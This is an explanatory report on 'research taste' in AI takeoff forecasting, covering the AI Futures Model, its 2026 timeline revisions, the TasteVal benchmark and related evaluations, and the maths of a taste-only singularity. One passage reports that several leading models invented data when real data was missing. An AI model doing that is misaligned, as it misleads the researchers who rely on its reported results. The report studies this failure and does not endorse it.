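Real companies fall in between, since leaders choose the broad direction but leave many smaller decisions to others. The more leaders already decide what gets done, the more the model overstates how much AI taste will speed up research before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists. After that point, the two versions of the lab improve at the same rate because AI makes all the decisions in both.

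The modelers replied that they had meant to replace the average with another way of combining researchers, but had run out of time. They thought a realistic version would be complicated because it would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. They also noted that the model leaves out ways people and AI could complement each other. For example, an AI might be better at interpreting results while a person is better at choosing problems, and the two together could outperform either one.

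### Does the scale hold beyond the human range?

Kwa also doubted that anyone could extend the taste scale far beyond the human range. He calculated that a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median would have ideas 3.7^(9/3) ≈ 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and said he had no idea whether that was true. (He rounded 3.09 to 3; the unrounded figure gives 45.) The model places a superintelligent AI researcher almost exactly at this level, so his objection applies to a milestone that the forecasts rely on.

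In reply, the modelers cited a survey with 12 responses, which they said to take with "a huge grain of salt". They used the responses to compare how much taste increases per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with how much it increases per standard deviation between the median and the top. If the lognormal assumption is right, the ratio of these two rates is 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

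In the model's units, the 90th-percentile researcher has a taste of about 1.7, and the top researcher's is a little over twice that. The survey supports this pattern among people, though it collected only 12 opinions. It provides no evidence about the range from 3 to 9 standard deviations, because no people exist in that range.

The modelers also replied that the model has an upper limit on taste, so AI taste grows more slowly than the simple formula implies. The formula remains a good approximation around the human range. The limit guards against absurdly large values in the long run, but it does little to answer Kwa's objection, because the AI Futures Project says the limits usually have little effect on the takeoff to superintelligence.

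The choice of scale matters as much as the limit. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes two ways to measure AI that is better than any person. One is by rank. For example, after effective compute grows a millionfold, an AI might be a million times rarer than the best human in a typical research field. The other is by standard deviations within a profession, which Redwood Research tentatively prefers because ranks seem too conservative at and above the top of the human range.

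The two scales give very different forecasts for taste. Suppose an AI matches the best researcher in a thousand, and its effective compute then grows by a factor of 40,000. If it gains 0.41 standard deviations per doubling, it becomes a superintelligent AI researcher with a taste of about 51. If its level instead becomes 10 times rarer with each factor of 10 in effective compute, it ends up as the best researcher in about 40 million, which is only 5.5 standard deviations above the median and gives a taste of about 10. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 5 in research effort, and nobody has data from beyond the human range that could decide between them.

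Even so, a model can forecast very rapid research without this extrapolation. METR's simpler model leaves out taste, and in most of its simulations research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

Kwa also questioned the boundary between taste and throughput. A superhuman researcher might find ways to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or organize thousands of AI coders so that they get in each other's way less than people do. He wasn't sure whether this would differ from having better taste. The modelers agreed that the model should ideally have separate penalties for people and AI working in parallel. Both kinds of labor currently have the same exponent of about 0.5, so a modeler who expects AI teams to coordinate better can represent this only by changing the exponent for both or by giving AI more taste.

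### What changed in 2026

The forecasters revised their timelines three times in 2026. In April they updated the inputs for coding automation but did not change the taste equations. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made what they called minor adjustments to some of the numbers for taste but kept the equations (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They did so because a then-unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research suggested that AI was improving at taste faster than Lifland had thought. Lifland raised his median for the slope setting from 2.1 to 2.3 and the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, who was publishing his own settings for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his at 3 and 4 because his slope was already higher than the others'.

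Lifland's two changes reinforce each other because the steeper slope moves AI up the scale faster and the larger ratio raises taste more with each step. If everything else stays the same, AI taste doubles about 0.29 times per doubling of effective compute instead of 0.25, and a superintelligent AI researcher has a taste of 4³ = 64 instead of 51.

Another change in August delays improvements in the AI's research taste. The earlier version applied each software improvement to the company's AI immediately. Lifland and colleagues now simulate the training run that a company needs before its AI can benefit from a new method. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

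The model's website also began to show progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability. The modelers assume that each factor of 10 in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. An AI's position on the taste scale, in standard deviations, therefore also rises linearly with its ECI score.

In November the forecasters kept the equations and the ranges for their inputs, but discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. METR had put Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its past speed, and attributed most of the increase to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4%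 chance of so large an effect by November.

In the median remaining simulation, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings from the previous December, it would have reached that level in May 2030. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. That date moved later when the forecasters also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, because this implied that the speedup had grown more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched only the November figure.

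The forecasters inferred taste from how fast a company was progressing rather than measuring it directly, and a simulation can match that speed with better taste, more productive coding or both. They also relied on simulations they had considered very unlikely three months earlier, so the equations themselves may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's settings and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

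As a check, they also made a simpler forecast from taste alone. In the model, if effective compute grows by the same percentage every year, the AI's research taste rises by the same number of standard deviations every year, so a forecaster can extend a straight line to the level of the top researcher. Assuming that progress continues at its recent pace and automation doesn't speed it up any further, AI reaches that level in July 2027, or September 2027 after allowing for uncertainty in the settings.

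## Can research taste be measured apart from coding skill and compute?

The speed of a company's progress can't show whether its AI has better taste or just writes better code. Most benchmarks of AI research have a similar problem, because an agent that writes its own code may score well either because it chose good experiments or because its code had few bugs.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure research taste separately from coding skill and compute. They published it in October 2026, and it is the P-Zero Research evaluation that Lifland used for the August revision. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported its design, so it is not fully independent of the forecasters who use it.

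### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The Researcher is the model under test. It describes an experiment in words, studies the results and decides what to try next, but it can't write or run experiment code. The Coder implements what the Researcher describes and reports what happened. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

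The Coder also must not contribute its own taste, so it may not run extra experiments, explain results or suggest next steps. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back instead of filling the gap. Other AI models monitor the messages in both directions and reject vague experiment descriptions and any report that contains research advice.

The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into the training data of future models, but they published an example task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is the trained model's average prediction error, with every language counting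 equally.

The pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether that much repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and navigation menus, and which of these questions to test with the limited computing time.

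Each run has 40 hours on one H100 chip and must finish within 120 hours of wall-clock time. Only hours when the chip is busy count toward the 40, so a model can think between experiments without using them up. The Researcher sees its score on one dataset, and the final result comes from another that it never sees.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts directed the same Coder with the same budgets and had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field.

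The expert baseline on each task is the best human attempt, from an average of three attempts per task, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt. If taste varies among researchers as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three researchers would usually have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste.

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste with a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model matches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2.

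Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. For example, if the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert reached that score in 10, the model's multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

This works best when the two researchers are roughly equal. A model that goes far beyond the expert's best score gets credit only for how soon it reached that score. All models that finish below the expert's first submission get the same multiplier on that task.

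To extend the scale, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. For example, a new model with a multiplier of 1.5 relative to a reference model twice as efficient as the expert would have a multiplier of 1.5 × 2 = 3 relative to the expert. The figures for the best models therefore depend partly on comparisons between AI systems, and the conversion rate varies up to ninefold across tasks. When they compared every model directly with the experts instead, the multiplier's recent growth was about as fast.

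A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't use the result of one experiment to design another that is already running.

### How quickly has experimental taste improved?

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The table gives results for nine of them, with 95% intervals. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

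| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 (0.22 to 0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
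| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |

The expert baseline needed less than 3 of its 40 hours to match the final score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, needed less than half the expert's compute. It is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1, so it is unclear whether the other leading models beat the experts.

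The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another. An unusually favorable set of tasks would raise all the models' multipliers together. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

Before December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54), which is growth by a factor of about 1.8 per year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), a factor of 16 per year. The interval for the recent trend corresponds to annual growth by a factor of anywhere from about 5 to more than 100.

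The trend speeds up at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. A steady trend would produce such a clear break by chance less than one time in a thousand. The date is less certain, since only 48% of the resampled datasets put the break exactly on that date. Leaving out the two newest models hardly changes the recent doubling time, but the faster trend covers less than a year.

Faster progress in AI generally could explain part of the change. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by comparing the multiplier with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 8.8) afterward. Together with the doubling times, these figures imply that the leading models gained about 1.1 points a month before the break and 1.5 after it. Most of the change therefore came from taste rising faster with each point of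 general capability.

Takeoff models need the rate at which taste improves with general capability, and Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of it into both the AI Futures Model and an economic model of self-improvement. The AI Futures Model assumes that each ECI point multiplies AI taste by the same factor, but on TasteVal the factor was much larger after December 2025 than before.

### Why have final scores risen more slowly?

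Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months), and the trend showed no significant break. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose only from 0.70 to 1.14.

The two measures can diverge because progress on a task slows during a run. Suppose the expert's score is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10 / 40 = 0.25, because the expert reached that score in 10 hours. A later model that reaches 1.0 only after the full 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier quadruples even though the final score rises by only a quarter. When the expert's curve is flatter, the same gain in score corresponds to more compute.

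The compute multiplier is closer to what research taste means in a takeoff model, where better taste works like a larger supply of experiments and a separate term handles diminishing returns. But if an AI matches an expert's result in half the time, its value to a company depends on how the company can use the time saved. A company with many separate problems can solve twice as many. If it needs a much better solution to the same problem, the saved time is worth less, and the slow rise in final scores is the better guide.

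Newer models make more use of the later hours. After the first 30 hours of chip time, Fable 5.1 still improved its chosen solution in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings.

### Does the multiplier measure taste alone?

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could hide some of a model's ability, because people often learn about an experiment by writing and debugging it. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the same tasks as a single agent that wrote and ran its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the divided setup. The ratio of the divided setup's multiplier to the single agent's was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the division had no detectable effect. However, the single agent did about three times as many training runs and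 produced only half as many scored solutions.

This check covered one model, and a fixed Coder doesn't remove every advantage of knowing how to code. A Researcher who understands training code can better judge how much chip time an experiment will take, or write a description that the Coder can follow the first time. The monitor rejected about 5.6 descriptions per run from the best human experts, mostly for being too vague, but only about 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time and became rarer as people got used to the system, so they probably didn't hold the experts back much.

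The multiplier holds experiment compute fixed, but not the compute a model spends on thinking. At low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.0 had multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, and each run cost 53% more. Because the interval includes 1, the extra thinking may have had no effect, but the comparison across effort settings suggests that a company can gain some research taste by running the same model for longer.

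In the transcripts, the version that thought for longer often predicted an experiment's result and listed reasons to stop it early. Good predictions should save compute by avoiding experiments whose outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately on 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Each model was given a description of an experiment and the scores of the experiments before it, then predicted that experiment's score.

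Predicting that each experiment would repeat the previous score gave an error of 0.608, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Because identical runs vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.211. The best models have closed half of the gap between those figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year, so better forecasts of individual results probably explain little of the sudden rise in the compute multiplier.

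Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for signs of originality. They used an AI model with web access to sort 540 final solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published components.
- Modified: a published component with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

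None of the 540 was Invented, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful tenth of runs. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The human experts didn't invent anything either (20% of their solutions were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified), so the lack of inventions doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. The tasks may explain it, since a person with 40 hours on one chip can do well by combining known methods. The results might be quite different for progress that depends on something as new as the transformer was in 2017.

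Models also remain worse than the best experts at deciding whether a result is real, which is one part of experimental taste. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to see how much its score varied by chance. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. A single multiplier can therefore rise above 1 while one component of taste stays below the human level.

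### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal's largest omission is the choice of problems, since people have already decided what the Researcher should improve and how to score it. If AI improves more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, TasteVal's trend overstates the growth of research taste as a whole.

Researchers also rarely have such a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by hiding the scoring method and telling the model only that one existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The figures for the harder versions also compare models that lacked the scoring method with experts who had it, so they are a lower bound on how the models would compare with experts under equal conditions.

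Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 usually held out some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so hiding the metric seems to lower the level of taste without clearly changing how fast it improves.

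Another weakness of TasteVal is the scale of its experiments. Leading companies train on thousands of chips, run experiments in parallel and have teams that must coordinate. A method that looks good on one chip may stop helping on a larger run. A researcher with good taste has to anticipate that, but TasteVal doesn't test this skill.

Other features of the evaluation may make the models look worse than they are. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123 because it included about $119 per hour in salary. A company could spend the difference on more thinking or several attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to tune the software around each model, and they note that AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically for experimental taste.

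### Tests that use human opinion or citations

Other researchers have tested whether AI can recognize a good idea before anyone tries it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs. Human experts would have been right on an estimated 77%.

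Even Fable 5 was barely above chance, since guessing gives 50% on average and could easily give anything from 40% to 60% on so few pairs. None of the other models was clearly better than guessing, including Opus 5, which used compute about as well as the expert baseline on TasteVal.

The standard that the models failed to meet was hard to establish. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score 135 AI-written proposals, with four assigned to each group. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

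When researchers still disagreed, it was often because they made different predictions about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, or because they weighed importance and tractability differently. Some had misread the proposal. So on the comparisons that Baig and colleagues discarded, a model could disagree with one expert and agree with another who was equally qualified.

TASTE and TasteVal differ in what counts as a right answer. In TasteVal, ideas are judged by experimental results, and a model can try more than 20 experiments in a run and learn from each, so it can score well even if its first guesses are poor. In TASTE, a model judges each pair of proposals without running anything, and its answer counts as correct only if it matches a researcher's opinion. The proposals concern problems such as detecting deceptive AI, where even the completed research may not show who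 was right.

In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguished taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and doubted that training a model to do well on one hard-to-verify benchmark would easily carry over to others. On this view, AI could be very good at making training more efficient and still be bad at judging safety research.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgment. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. TASTE may therefore underestimate these models' research judgment.

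TastyBench, from December 2025, judged research ideas by citations instead of opinions. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through rewards, by how quickly each gathered citations in its first 15 months. It then gave models short descriptions of the papers' ideas, without the results, and asked them to pick the better idea from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, and longer descriptions helped little.

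Citations are a weak measure of taste, as TastyBench's creators acknowledged. A paper can spread quickly because a famous company published it or because it came with convenient code, and a model couldn't learn either fact from a description of the idea. Results from both benchmarks indicate that models had poor taste in 2025. On TasteVal, GPT-5 needed roughly eight times as much compute as the expert baseline. TastyBench can't show whether taste improved in 2026 because the models it tested were from 2025.

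*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the papers researchers later published. Models with access to papers published through 2025 in four fields of AI research produced more than 90,000 proposals, and an AI judge checked how often these matched papers published in 2026. Researchers rarely duplicate each other, so the human standard was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The AI proposals reached only 18% of that level.

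The AIs often identified the same problems as the human papers but seldom proposed the same approach. For example, both might address how to reduce the time a model spends loading parts of itself from memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded, while an AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did little to close the gap.

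An idea can be good even if it doesn't match a published paper. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, yet human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Ratings from reviewers who didn't know the source of each document are better evidence. On a scale of 100, these reviewers gave the human papers 71 for expected success and the AI proposals 50, with a much smaller gap in presentation. But Zhong and colleagues used small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so their results are weak evidence about the models that beat the experts on TasteVal.

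### Can AI choose its own experiments?

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing how well models choose problems, and it used stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent read a new paper about language models and proposed five small experiments inspired by it. The agent then predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Other agents carried out all the experiments, including the ones ranked last, so Kanke could see what would have been missed by running only the top-ranked ones.

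AI judges rated 194 of 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the non-obvious experiments, while Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal, more often checked claims the paper had already made. A model's rank in experimental taste may therefore be a poor guide to how original its questions are.

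An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Reading the code and searching the literature didn't measurably improve the agents' predictions. A fresh copy of the same model predicted the outcomes about as well when given only the paper and the list of experiments.

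Lifland's early simulation treated taste as the ability to pick the best of many candidates. Kanke's results suggest that current agents are better at thinking of good candidates than at choosing among them. But the agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they had less reason to rank them carefully than a researcher who could run only one.

AI judges also decided which experiments were valuable. This is a serious weakness because AI models predicted experts' preferences poorly in TASTE. The measured results of the experiments don't depend on AI judges, but they can't show whether a question was worth asking.

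Agents also tend to have the same ideas. For one of the papers, all eight single agents and teams that used the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument in its appendix. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) similarly reports that AI-written ideas cover a substantially narrower range of problems and contributions than human ones. A company that relied on many copies of one model might therefore run good experiments but miss whole lines of research. TasteVal would not detect this because it tests single runs.

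### Do current systems lack research taste?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves. In presenting the case against a fast takeoff, it states that current systems "demonstrably lack" research taste and the ability to select problems.

TasteVal's results from three months later contradict this for experimental taste. On tasks with a clear score, the best model used compute more efficiently than the best of several experts, at a small fraction of the cost. Eight small tasks are not frontier research, so the result may not extend that far, but this limitation does not show that models lack the ability.

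Much of the evidence that Chen and colleagues cite concerns honesty and reliability rather than research taste. In one benchmark, seven leading models invented data when the real data was missing. In another, AI-written papers looked as good as average conference submissions until reviewers examined the code and results behind them. An agent with these problems could still choose good experiments, although a company would find it harder to trust the results.

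In a more relevant test, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals submitted to a machine-learning conference and were too optimistic about which were sound. Together with TASTE, this result supports the narrower claim that AI systems in mid-2026 were unreliable at judging other people's research plans.

The claim about selecting problems is harder to assess because hardly anyone has measured that skill. Chen and colleagues distinguish between judging a proposed direction, which researchers can at least compare with expert opinion, and noticing that a question is no longer worth answering. An AI could excel at improving a score without noticing that the score no longer matters. People still make these decisions. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment in which METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

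Chen and colleagues suggest ways to test for this ability. One is to give a system an outdated or badly chosen objective and score it on whether it notices, instead of on how well it optimizes. Another is to record when a system abandons a line of research that is still producing better scores, then check whether later work proves the decision right. They argue that researchers could already build such a benchmark, but knew of none as of July 2026.

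## When can better taste alone make AI progress accelerate?

A company that has fully automated its AI research and can't get more chips can still speed up its research if the AI's taste improves. Better taste raises software efficiency, which improves taste again, but each software improvement is harder to find than the last.

If the gains in taste outweigh this growing difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this case a taste-only singularity. If the gains are too small, progress gradually slows until the company gets more chips.

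### Comparing two exponents

Whether better taste alone makes progress accelerate depends on β and m. β sets how much more research effort further progress requires as software improves. m is the number of times the AI's taste doubles whenever effective compute (E) doubles, so taste is proportional to E^m. Training compute is fixed in this example, so effective compute grows only as fast as software efficiency (S), and taste is also proportional to S^m.

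Experiment throughput is fixed too, so research effort grows only through taste. The law for software progress becomes

dS/dt = constant × S^(1−β) × S^m

Dividing both sides by S gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

If m is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If m equals β, the growth rate stays constant, and if m is smaller, it falls.

In the AI Futures Project's median case from December 2025, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling of software efficiency makes taste 2^0.248 = 1.19 times as good, but steady growth would require 2^0.315 = 1.24 times as much research effort. The growth rate therefore falls by about 5% with each doubling.

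The modelers express the same comparison in doublings of taste. For taste to double, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m), which is about four doublings in the median case. Meanwhile, the growth rate of S changes by a factor of

(2^(1/m))^(m−β) = 2^(1−β/m)

If growth is faster by this factor, the next doubling of taste takes less time by the same factor. Let b be the length of one taste doubling divided by the length of the one before. Then

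b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median case gives b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2, so each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last. The ratio m/β is 0.79, below the threshold of 1.

The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 did not use m or β, but the modelers later worked out that its guesses implied a b of about 0.7. Solving the formula for m/β gives about 2.1, so taste in that forecast improved roughly twice as fast as steady growth requires.

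The table shows how long several doublings of taste would take if the first took six months:

| b | m/β | Time for 4 doublings | Time for 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (December 2025 median) | 0.79 | 32 months | 99 months |
| 1 (threshold) | 1 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 2.1 | 15 months | 19 months |

A Superhuman AI Researcher needs a little under four doublings of taste to become a superintelligent AI researcher. It would complete them only about twice as fast with the AI 2027 value of b as with the newer median, but it would complete eight doublings five times as fast. Whether b is above or below 1 therefore matters more the further AI can improve beyond the human range.

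With b = 0.7, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months, which is why the modelers call this a singularity. In practice, AI would reach some limit first. The formula can't give a b below 0.5, because β/m can't be negative, so each doubling would take at least half as long as the one before even if new ideas never became harder to find. The modelers consider this minimum a limitation of their model, although b = 0.5 already allows very fast takeoffs.

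### How likely is a taste-only singularity?

The median case is below the threshold, but the inputs are uncertain enough that many simulations are above it. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, taste doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

Early automation makes the singularity more likely in the model. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower b than AI 2027. One reason is the assumption that progress in coding and progress in taste are correlated, which is a judgment. Without that assumption, we could infer less about the speed of takeoff from an early date for automated coding.

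If β stays at 0.315, m has to rise by 27% to reach the threshold. Lifland's changes in August 2026 raised m by about 16%, to 0.29, which would bring b down from 1.2 to about 1.07.

The value of β is at least as uncertain as that of m. A forecaster can estimate it from past progress, because when software efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing as fast as S^β. This means that

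β = doublings of research effort per year / doublings of software efficiency per year

Suppose research effort has been doubling every year. If software efficiency has been growing 10-fold per year, or 3.3 doublings, β is 0.30. Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold per year, which puts β between 1 and 0.18. With m at 0.248, b is about 8 at the slow end of that interval and 0.8 at the fast end. On these assumptions, better taste alone can produce a singularity only if software efficiency has been growing more than 16-fold per year. Nobody has measured past progress precisely enough to tell whether it has.

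METR's simpler model uses values of β from 0.3 to 1, so the AI Futures Project's median is near the optimistic end. If β were 1, AI taste would have to improve four times as fast as in the median case to reach the threshold.

Apart from the slope of AI taste, several inputs could stretch the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years:

- the ratio between top and median researchers
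- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- the taste of the first Automated Coder
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labor
- how far AI must improve beyond a Superhuman AI Researcher to match top experts in other fields.

Some of these inputs lengthen takeoff without changing b. For example, if the first Automated Coder has poor taste, it must improve more before it can replace human researchers, but its improvement follows the same formula.

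### Fast takeoff below the threshold

The threshold applies to a company with a fixed supply of chips. Real companies keep buying more, and the AI Futures Model includes this growth. Many of its simulations reach superintelligence quickly even though taste alone would not make progress accelerate.

Better taste amplifies the effect of extra chips. Suppose training compute and experiment compute both double every year, and the company has so much coding labor that only chips limit its experiments. With the exponent of 0.65 from the model's throughput formula, experiment throughput doubles 0.65 times per year. If taste never improved, software efficiency would settle at a growth rate of

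0.65 / β = 0.65 / 0.315 = 2.1 doublings per year

If taste improves as E^m, it adds m doublings of research effort for every doubling of training compute or software efficiency. Research effort still has to grow as fast as S^β, so the steady growth rate becomes

(0.65 + m) / (β − m) = 0.898 / 0.067 = 13 doublings per year

As m gets closer to β, the divisor shrinks and the amplification grows. Growth takes time to reach this rate. A company starting from 2.1 doublings per year would reach about 7 per year after three years, and the model's limits on taste might slow it later. Still, a company just below the threshold could progress several times as fast as one whose taste never improved.

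An exchange between Kwa and the modelers showed how much growth in compute matters. Kwa raised a setting for coding progress from 0.90 to 1.00, and the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four, even though the setting is unrelated to taste. One of the modelers then delayed the Automated Coder until around January 2040 in two different ways, and both times superintelligence followed 4 years and 2 months later. The modeler thought a later takeoff was slower mainly because compute grows more slowly by then, so new chips contribute less.

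Kokotajlo wasn't sure that later takeoffs would be slower. By 2040, companies would own far more chips, and the first AI to automate research might use them inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

Further automation of coding also contributes, but less and less as experiments come to depend on hardware. With all these effects included, 26% of Lifland's December simulations went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three. The median was about five years.

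The forecasters expected a faster takeoff than their model predicted. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within one year to 30% and within three years to 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips and with the rest of the economy. It also assumes that research will always need the same mix of labor and chips, whereas a company with almost unlimited AI labor could switch to problems that require fewer experiments. Lifland thought that correcting the model's unknown errors would more likely point to a slower takeoff than a faster one, but gave this less weight than the reasons for a faster takeoff. After such adjustments, Lifland's median was 2 years and Kokotajlo's was 1.5.

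These adjustments are large (Lifland's reduced the median by more than half) and have little to do with taste, so the 38% chance of a taste-only singularity is not the forecasters' estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff.

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead added maximum and minimum takeoff lengths to the simulations. Each simulation was equally likely to have a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or none, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Each also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, because real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than the equations contain.

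### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

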